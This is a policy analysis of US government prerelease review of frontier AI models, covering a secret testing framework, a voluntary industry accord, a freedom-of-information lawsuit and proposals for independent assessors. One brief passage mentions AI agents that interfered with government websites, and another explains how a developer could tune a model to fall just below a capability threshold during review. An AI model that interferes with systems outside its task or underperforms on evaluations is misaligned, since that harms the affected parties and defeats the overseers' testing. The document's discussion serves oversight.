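The White House official and CNBC's sources could both be right, the official about the law and the sources about what happened. When officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, Anthropic's newest models were still under export controls. OpenAI knew the government could take a competitor's product off the market overnight, so it had good reason to agree. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called its own arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

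OpenAI complied, but it objected in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that such restrictions keep the best tools from users, developers and cyber defenders. After officials and the company agreed on a broad release, Sam Altman told CNBC that the process had been "very productive". His praise is weak evidence that he welcomed the restrictions, because OpenAI still needed officials' goodwill for its next model.

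The arrangement remained unclear after the August framework. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership of the trusted partner programme as among the most sought-after in corporate America, even though people outside the administration were confused about how the programme worked.

### Keeping new models from British testers

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Politico broke the story on 24 September, citing a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from ONCD and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg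 the next day. The sourcing is therefore stronger than for the July dispute.

The American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This makes some sense, because Mythos found flaws in classified American systems within hours, and officials would want to fix such flaws before another government could find them with the same model. The official also said this had been policy for "every new frontier model". If so, the Americans must have tested Mythos very early, because UK AISI published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

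Anthropic appears to have complied. It released its Mythos 5.1 model only to a group of American organisations and did not give it to UK AISI. It said it was working with the government to extend access to partners abroad. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI also held back a model.

The request could seriously reduce joint testing before release. Suppose American agencies use their full 30 days and trusted partners then have the model for 13 days, as they did with GPT-5.6. If UK AISI gets access when the partners do, it has 13 days before public release. That is enough time to run many automated hacking tests, but probably not enough for the developer to redesign a weak safeguard.

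The delay would also sideline the British institute, which is better funded than CAISI. It would be more sensible to let the British institute test safeguards while American agencies search their own systems for flaws, perhaps over a secure connection that the developer controls. The two institutes can still examine open-weight models together, as they did with Kimi K3.

### The White House Accord

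The six companies that signed the White House Accord on 29 September promised to police themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the Accord calls for. Administration officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates for each layer, according to CNA (2026).

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | Date |
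|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
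| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The agreement creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text is only 308 words long, according to AP, and doesn't include the specific guidelines for tests and public reports that companies accepted under Biden. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told AP that self-regulation had consistently failed. The White House did not directly answer AP's questions about how it would monitor the companies.

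Amodei and Sacks disagreed about how much the Accord settles. Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Sacks, who is advising Trump on AI again, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The Accord leaves room for future laws.

The Super Intelligence Force is supposed to put the Accord into practice. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the intelligence director who helps lead the Force, may let the industry set up its own regulatory body for safety and security standards. If the Force's 120-day period began when Trump announced the Force on 4 October, it ends on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' final deadline.

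The Force has no publicly known power to block a model, but some of its members run agencies that have legal powers. Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC, which said after the White House signing that it had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers. The White House has also begun to call some duties compulsory. When Anthropic disclosed that its agents had interfered with government websites, the White House told AP that reporting and repairing such incidents was "not optional".

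### How company audits differ from government review

An auditor under the Accord checks whether a company's controls work, while a government reviewer measures what the model can do and helps decide who should get it first. For example, an auditor might confirm that a company ran all its hacking tests and fixed every failure. Even if the auditor did this properly, the NSA could then test the same model against a secret technique and find that it can break into a system the company had never heard of.

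But an audit can cover things that the federal review misses. EO 14409 covers hacking abilities before a planned release, whereas the Accord also covers biological and chemical risks and models in training. An auditor who examined OpenAI's test controls in the spring might have noticed the weaknesses that later let its models reach Hugging Face. Meta, which signed the Accord and publishes some open-weight models, could in principle have its auditor examine one that the August framework does not cover.

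The main weakness of an audit under the Accord is its limited independence. The company hires the auditor and can presumably choose not to rehire it. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, told AP that both internal teams and outside evaluators could face undue pressure. Government testers don't depend on the company for their pay, though they may face pressure from politicians. An audit would be more convincing if another body chose the auditor, or if the auditor had to report serious failures directly to the government.

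### Options for what comes next

Congress and the administration could keep the voluntary system, give the industry more responsibility, or require some form of review. The options differ mainly in who makes the final decision and what happens when a company refuses to cooperate.

| Option | Who decides on a release | If the company refuses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | The company | The order sets no penalty | EO 14409 |
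| Industry self-regulatory body | The company, under industry rules | The body could discipline its members | The body Clayton may permit |
| Mandatory testing | The company, after the test or a missed government deadline | It breaks the law | Representative Josh Gottheimer's bill |
| Power to block | The company, unless the government intervenes | The government can stop the release | Amodei's June proposal |
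| Licensing | The government | It cannot lawfully release the model | The June export letter, for foreign users |
| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody, for systems under the ban | Building the system is illegal | The Sanders–Casar bill |

A self-regulatory body writes rules for its industry and disciplines members that break them. The model in American finance is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine stockbrokers or expel them from the business. It has that power because the law requires most brokers to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. An AI body without similar legal backing could write useful standards, but companies could leave if they disliked a decision.

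Mandatory testing could also involve private organisations. Representative Lori Trahan wants the largest developers to publish safety plans, comply with them and submit to outside audits. In remarks quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, she proposes that the government accredit private evaluators to work inside the companies and call in regulators when they find failures. This would get around CAISI's shortage of staff, but the government would still need enough experts to check the evaluators. The Congressional Research Service lists other proposals from before August, including a civil rights bill that would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment and a draft bill on transparency and security testing.

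A few days before the June export order, Amodei proposed something between mandatory testing and licensing. He wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks. A company would presumably not have to wait for approval, as it would under a licensing system, but could release the model unless officials objected and had evidence to support their objection. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

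The most restrictive option is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal AI department. A ban would make prerelease review unnecessary for the systems it covered, but officials would still have to test models to find out which had the forbidden traits. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, but neither ban is law.

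### The case for binding review

A voluntary system works only as long as every important developer cooperates. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. A careful company that submits its model may lose a month of sales to a competitor that does not, whereas a binding rule would make the competitor wait just as long. David Robinson, who recently left a senior safety job at OpenAI, told AP that the Accord was "no substitute for hard law", because companies now measure the time between generations of models in weeks.

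A law could also restrain the government by requiring officials to give reasons, meet deadlines and treat similar models alike. This is a strong argument even for people who dislike regulation, because the alternative in 2026 was pressure without clear rules. Commerce imposed the June letter on one company overnight, with no published standard or public evidence. Insurance Journal concluded that the administration had moved towards the licensing system its own order disclaimed. Just Security warns that unless the government adopts broader safety rules, it may have no choice but to keep sending private, one-off directives.

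### The case against it

Opponents worry most about speed and China. Sacks wrote "This is how you lose the AI race" in July, after the launch of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), he argues that restricting access departs from the pro-innovation strategy Trump set out a year earlier.

Since developers can train their next models during a review, lost sales abroad are a bigger concern than slower research. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios, in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), that Chinese open models would be an attractive back-up for some uses, although China remained well behind in chips and data centres. A foreign bank can plan for a model that arrives a month late, but not for one that may be withdrawn without warning. The Anthropic case is therefore better evidence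 against sudden, unexplained restrictions than against a fixed-length review. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the June ban also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries.

Another objection is that rules favour companies that can afford to comply. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it promoted fear to get rules that would burden its competitors. Suppose a review occupies five engineers for six weeks. At $250,000 a year each, they cost about $144,000, a negligible amount for Anthropic. A start-up with 20 engineers would lose a quarter of them for those six weeks. A capability threshold would exempt most small companies for now, but cheaper models are getting better at hacking, so the government would eventually have to pay for small companies'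 tests or offer them a shorter process.

The most serious objection is that the government could misuse a power to block models for political ends. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. This shows how easily a safety decision can become part of a political feud. It does not prove that officials acted out of spite, since they had received a security complaint from a company that invests in Anthropic. But a permanent power to block models would be available to every later administration, including ones that wanted to punish a company for its politics.

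This danger exists even without a new law, because officials have already used export controls in this way. A right to appeal would help less than it seems, since a six-month court case is little use to a developer that expects to replace its model after 49 days. Developers need protection during the review itself, which De Mooy's proposals for published categories, written explanations and a firm deadline would provide. A narrow law could set those limits, require tests, and let officials block a release only on evidence that an independent assessor had checked. Such a law would address more of the problems of 2026 than either the voluntary order or a general licence.

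## How much can the public, Congress and outside researchers see?

Outsiders can read the order that created the federal review, but not the rules for running it, the test that determines which models it covers, or the results. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even say they took part, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September.

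| Item | What outsiders know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| EO 14409 | The full text | The legal advice behind it |
| August framework | Its title, date and length, plus press accounts of its contents | The text |
| Benchmark | That it measures advanced cyber capabilities | The tasks and the kinds of skill they test |
| Threshold | That the NSA's director applies it | The level, and whether it rises as models improve |
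| Participating developers | Some of the companies at the August briefing | A full list, and which models each has submitted |
| Results of individual reviews | Nothing from the government | Scores, conclusions and advice to developers |
| Criteria for trusted partners | The order's general aims, such as protecting critical infrastructure | How officials choose between candidates |
| Trusted partners | An outside count of roughly 100 by early August | A full list |
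| Disagreements between testers and developers | The June dispute over Fable 5, which arose outside the review | Whether any developer has contested a result |

Most public knowledge of the August framework comes from people who attended private briefings. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune on 4 August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only a select group of companies would know the details. A news article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among these companies. In September Sam Altman told Axios that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review.

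Secondhand accounts are an unreliable guide to important rules. Axios reported a limit on government employees' access. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a non-profit that is suing for the text, cites the same article for a different rule, which would restrict access for the company's own employees during the 30 days. If the filing is right, a developer could not finish its own tests while the government ran theirs, and a review would delay the release by the full month. Reading the text would settle the question.

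### The freedom of information case

Protect Democracy, an organisation whose stated mission is to keep the United States from becoming more authoritarian, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. On 1 September it sued four agencies. It also wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority officials rely on, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), published on its website. Its lawyers told the court that several groups needed answers soon, including investors, independent researchers studying the same risks, and California legislators voting on their own AI standards.

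The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, but on 30 October ONCD declined to release the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small website that follows AI disputes, summarises the index that came with the refusal. It lists 30 records, 60 pages in all:

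- the framework, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government identified as its record of the legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI companies, dated between 25 June and 17 September, that name trusted partners.

The most revealing part is the messages, which Bot Mutiny describes as identifying partners "cleared" for access to a covered model before its release. That description fits Altman's account of "customer by customer" approval much better than it fits the White House's insistence that companies alone decide. The first message is dated the day before OpenAI opened its restricted preview of GPT-5.6, but the government has not said which models the messages concern.

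The record contains little about legal authority. The draft order includes a discussion of legal powers between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, but the index lists no finished legal opinion.

For the framework itself, ONCD cited national security, the confidentiality of internal deliberations, and a 2015 law that protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. The national security ground applies only to classified information, and a White House official had implied in August that the framework was not classified. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes the official as saying that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Perhaps only part of the document is classified, or officials classified it later. Protect Democracy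 argues that EO 14409 makes only the benchmark classified. That is a fair reading, but officials can classify a document without an order requiring it.

The claim about internal deliberations looks weaker, because that protection mainly covers advice and drafts. Forlini reported that the companies were reviewing a "current draft" on 4 August, but according to Allen, the White House says it finalised the framework on 1 August. OpenAI submitted a model for review about a month later. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has filed his own request for the text. He argued in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the order lack executive privilege. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

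### Why CAISI went quiet

CAISI used to be the public's best official source on what frontier models could do. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented EO 14409, according to unnamed people cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. White House officials had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but her statement did not explain the halt.

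CAISI seems to have stopped publishing assessments of American models, which are the ones the federal review covers. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported more broadly that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, but CAISI still published its assessments of the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. American models appeared in those assessments mainly for comparison.

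The original reason for the halt no longer applies either. Officials finalised the framework by early August, but CAISI has not resumed regular reports on American models. Congress began asking about the halt that month, according to the Associated Press. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI, and instead sent a statement about the Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science and technology advisers.

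The same article raised doubts about CAISI's independence. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the article doesn't name the office or give an example of a changed finding. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down results to suit the industry. Others told the news agency that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money.

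The White House could direct CAISI formally or informally, but an informal arrangement is worse because it may leave no record. If the instructions were in writing, a congressional committee or a court could later find out who had asked for a change and why.

CAISI's leadership has already changed for what look like political reasons. In April, the White House removed its director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, and some officials gave the Wall Street Journal the same explanation. Burns arguably should have stayed out of tests of Anthropic's models, but he could have done that and remained director. According to Transformer, CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's new models days before the June export order forced them offline, and its results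 had little influence on the decision.

### What Congress has asked for

On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. One of them, Mark Warner, is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and has more access to classified information than most members of Congress. His signature suggests that classified briefings had not answered the question either.

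The senators warned that a "black-box" process could push foreign and American customers towards Chinese models, because people cannot plan around rules they have not seen. They also asked the administration to work with Congress to put a public framework into law.

Two months later the text was still secret. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators had written to ask how much the industry had influenced it. Such letters cannot compel an answer. A committee can issue a subpoena, but the majority party controls the committees, and Democrats were in the minority.

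Congress had more leverage over Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, because the clearinghouse depends on legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire on 30 September. A senior official said in July that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. Protect Democracy argued that legislators should see the clearinghouse's terms before deciding whether to renew the law. The government's index lists no record of those terms, and ONCD cited the same law as a reason to withhold the framework and the messages about trusted partners.

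### Which secrets are worth keeping

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which generally favours light regulation, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". That distinction is about right, though some items don't fit clearly into either category.

The best argument for secrecy is that a model that has seen the test answers can score well without much skill. But that justifies withholding only the tasks and their answers. The NSA could still disclose what kinds of skills it tests, such as browser exploits and attacks on company networks, just as school examiners publish a syllabus but keep the exam questions secret.

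Whether to publish the exact threshold is a closer call. A developer that knew the passing score could tune its model to land just below it during the review and restore the missing skill later. A description in words, such as "can complete a long attack on an undefended company network without human help," would be harder to exploit. Most developers could use it to judge whether to expect a review, but they would not learn how many successes the NSA requires.

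Some results would also help attackers. They could use a report that describes an unpatched browser flaw, or a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, until someone fixes the problem and most of the danger passes. An overall score doesn't pose this danger even before a fix, because it doesn't include instructions for an attack.

Semafor's columnist adds that the government might learn something strategically valuable about attack and defence from the reviews and would want to keep it private. That would justify withholding any secret NSA techniques used in the benchmark, but not the review's timetable.

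Trade secrets cover a model's parameters, the way its developer trained it, and products the company has not announced. ONCD also applied the trade-secret argument to the names of trusted partners, which it says come from confidential customer lists. The argument has some merit, because a full list would show competitors who buys from whom and show hackers which organisations have access to a powerful model. The government could avoid both problems by publishing totals, such as 12 banks, nine software makers and four hospitals. These concerns do not apply to the criteria, which officials wrote themselves.

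Officials have also defended the secrecy by saying the document is still changing, according to The Daily Signal. Agencies often revise published rules and put a new date on them. None of the arguments for secrecy applies to the legal basis for the review, the number of reviews, or what restarts the 30-day period.

Semafor offers a different explanation, that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". On this view, AI testing is about as advanced as aviation was in the 1920s, and because nobody can certify a model as safe, the framework probably contains little that would reassure the public. This may well be correct, since even the best published hacking tests rest on a few attempts against undefended networks. But outside criticism helps an immature method more than a settled one. The Air Commerce Act of 1926, passed when nobody could certify an aeroplane as safe either, required the Commerce Department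 to investigate the causes of civil aircraft accidents and make them public.

Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objects that the public cannot judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks, or see which organisations are shaping the framework. Her second objection is stronger, because a list of the companies that commented on a draft would not help attackers. The public could not check sealed benchmarks even in a well-run system, so someone with a security clearance and no stake in the outcome has to check them.

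### How other testers publish

UK AISI's reports, including those on Mythos, show how much a government can release. They give success rates, computing budgets and descriptions of the institute's simulated networks, so outside researchers can decide for themselves how much to conclude from ten attempts.

UK AISI does not decide who gets a model first, which makes its job easier in one respect but means its reports do not show how to publish a threshold or a list of partners. It also depends on developers for access. If the White House keeps giving American agencies access first, outsiders will wait longer for British findings, while CAISI publishes little about American models to make up for the delay.

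Developers publish more than either government in the reports they release with new models, usually called system cards or model cards. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some but not let the companies publish them. Cards also cannot include classified results, and developers, who have products to sell, choose what else to include. Outside testing firms provide some check, but developers can limit their access or stop using them, as the Associated Press notes.

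The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers crash-test cars, publish the results and set national standards. Crash testing is a useful precedent for a government testing a private company's product and publishing an unflattering result. But federal testers usually buy cars that are already on sale, so their tests are no guide to handling a product before release. A detailed account of a successful hack can also help someone repeat it, whereas a published crash result does not help anyone cause a crash.

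Car safety testing does share the problem of leaked test questions. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a private American testing body, took seven small SUVs that had earned good ratings for a crash on the driver's side and ran the same crash on the passenger's side. Only one performed as well. Most manufacturers had strengthened the side they knew the institute would test. The institute then added a passenger-side test, which suggests that a public testing programme can stay useful if it keeps changing its tests.

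Drug approval is a closer match for a prerelease review. Tech Policy Press groups it with car safety and environmental permits as areas where the government publishes criteria, invites comment or keeps records that courts and journalists can later examine. American drug regulators keep an application confidential while they review it, then publish much of their reasoning once they approve the drug. The same timing would suit frontier models. However, a drug company needs approval before it can sell a drug, so regulators can insist on seeing its data and publishing their own analysis. An AI developer that dislikes publicity can decline a voluntary review.

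### An independent check on the benchmark

Under the plan for independent assessors from the Federation of American Scientists, the Defense Department would name several federally funded research and development centres. Contractors run these centres, which depend on federal money and work with a sponsoring agency for many years, according to Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026). The proposal suggests four:

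- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing

The proposal follows FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud computing services, in which outside assessors examine a service and government officials make the final decision. For frontier models, the NSA's director would still make that decision.

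The centres take no money from AI developers, but their independence from the government is less certain. The Congressional Research Service writes only that the relationship with a sponsor is "presumed" to allow objective advice. All four suggested centres have sponsors in the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. The NSA itself sponsors the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that centre would be a poor choice to check the NSA's work. Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute would be better, preferably with a contract that the NSA could not cancel on its own.

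The Federation of American Scientists calls the cost manageable because the centres already have contracts, buildings and staff, but the extra work would still need funding. If three leading developers each submitted a model every 49 days, there would be about 22 models to review a year. Two teams of five assessors could handle them if each review took 30 days, and would cost $2.5 million a year at $250,000 a person. Repeating one long hacking test 3,000 times on every model would add $6.6 million, at about $300,000 per model. The total of roughly $9 million is almost as much as CAISI's annual appropriation, but a very small sum for the Pentagon.

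The assessors would need full records of the tests as well as the scores, to rule out cheating. Most of an assessor's report would have to stay classified, but the centre could release one sentence for each review, saying whether it agreed with the NSA's decision. Congress could use a run of disagreements to decide what to investigate.

### Published criteria and short public summaries

The federation's other proposal, for NIST to publish function-based criteria for trusted partners, is cheaper. Three people working for two months at the same salary would cost $125,000. NIST would consult the directors of the NSA and CISA before publishing the criteria. One criterion might admit any company that maintains software running in more than a thousand hospitals. The partners' names could stay secret, but a rejected company could see which requirement it had failed to meet.

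Published criteria would also make secret choices of partners easier to check. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has staff with security clearances. If the administration cooperated, those staff could compare the partners named in the 28 messages with the criteria and report how many did not meet them, without naming any partner.

The government could also publish a one-page summary after each model's release. The summary could give the review's start and end dates, the kinds of skill officials tested, and whether the developer changed anything as a result or disputed the findings. Officials would withhold details of unpatched flaws until they were fixed. If each summary took one person a week, 22 summaries a year would cost about $106,000. The intelligence committees could receive the full results in a classified annex, the format the five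 senators requested in August.

Participation is voluntary, so developers would have to agree to these summaries. Some might object to publishing disputes. But OpenAI and Anthropic already include British findings in their own reports, and a summary of a clean review would help them sell their models.

Congress could strengthen CAISI. Transformer reported in July that the AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million a year. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. The draft would also move CAISI out of NIST and let it license private auditors. Developers would have to hire one of these auditors but would not have to follow its recommendations. Neither bill had become law at the time of the report.

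To end a halt in publication ordered by the White House, Congress would have to require CAISI to publish its assessments by a fixed date, perhaps 60 days after a model's release, and require anyone who wanted a passage removed to ask in writing. More money alone would not be enough.
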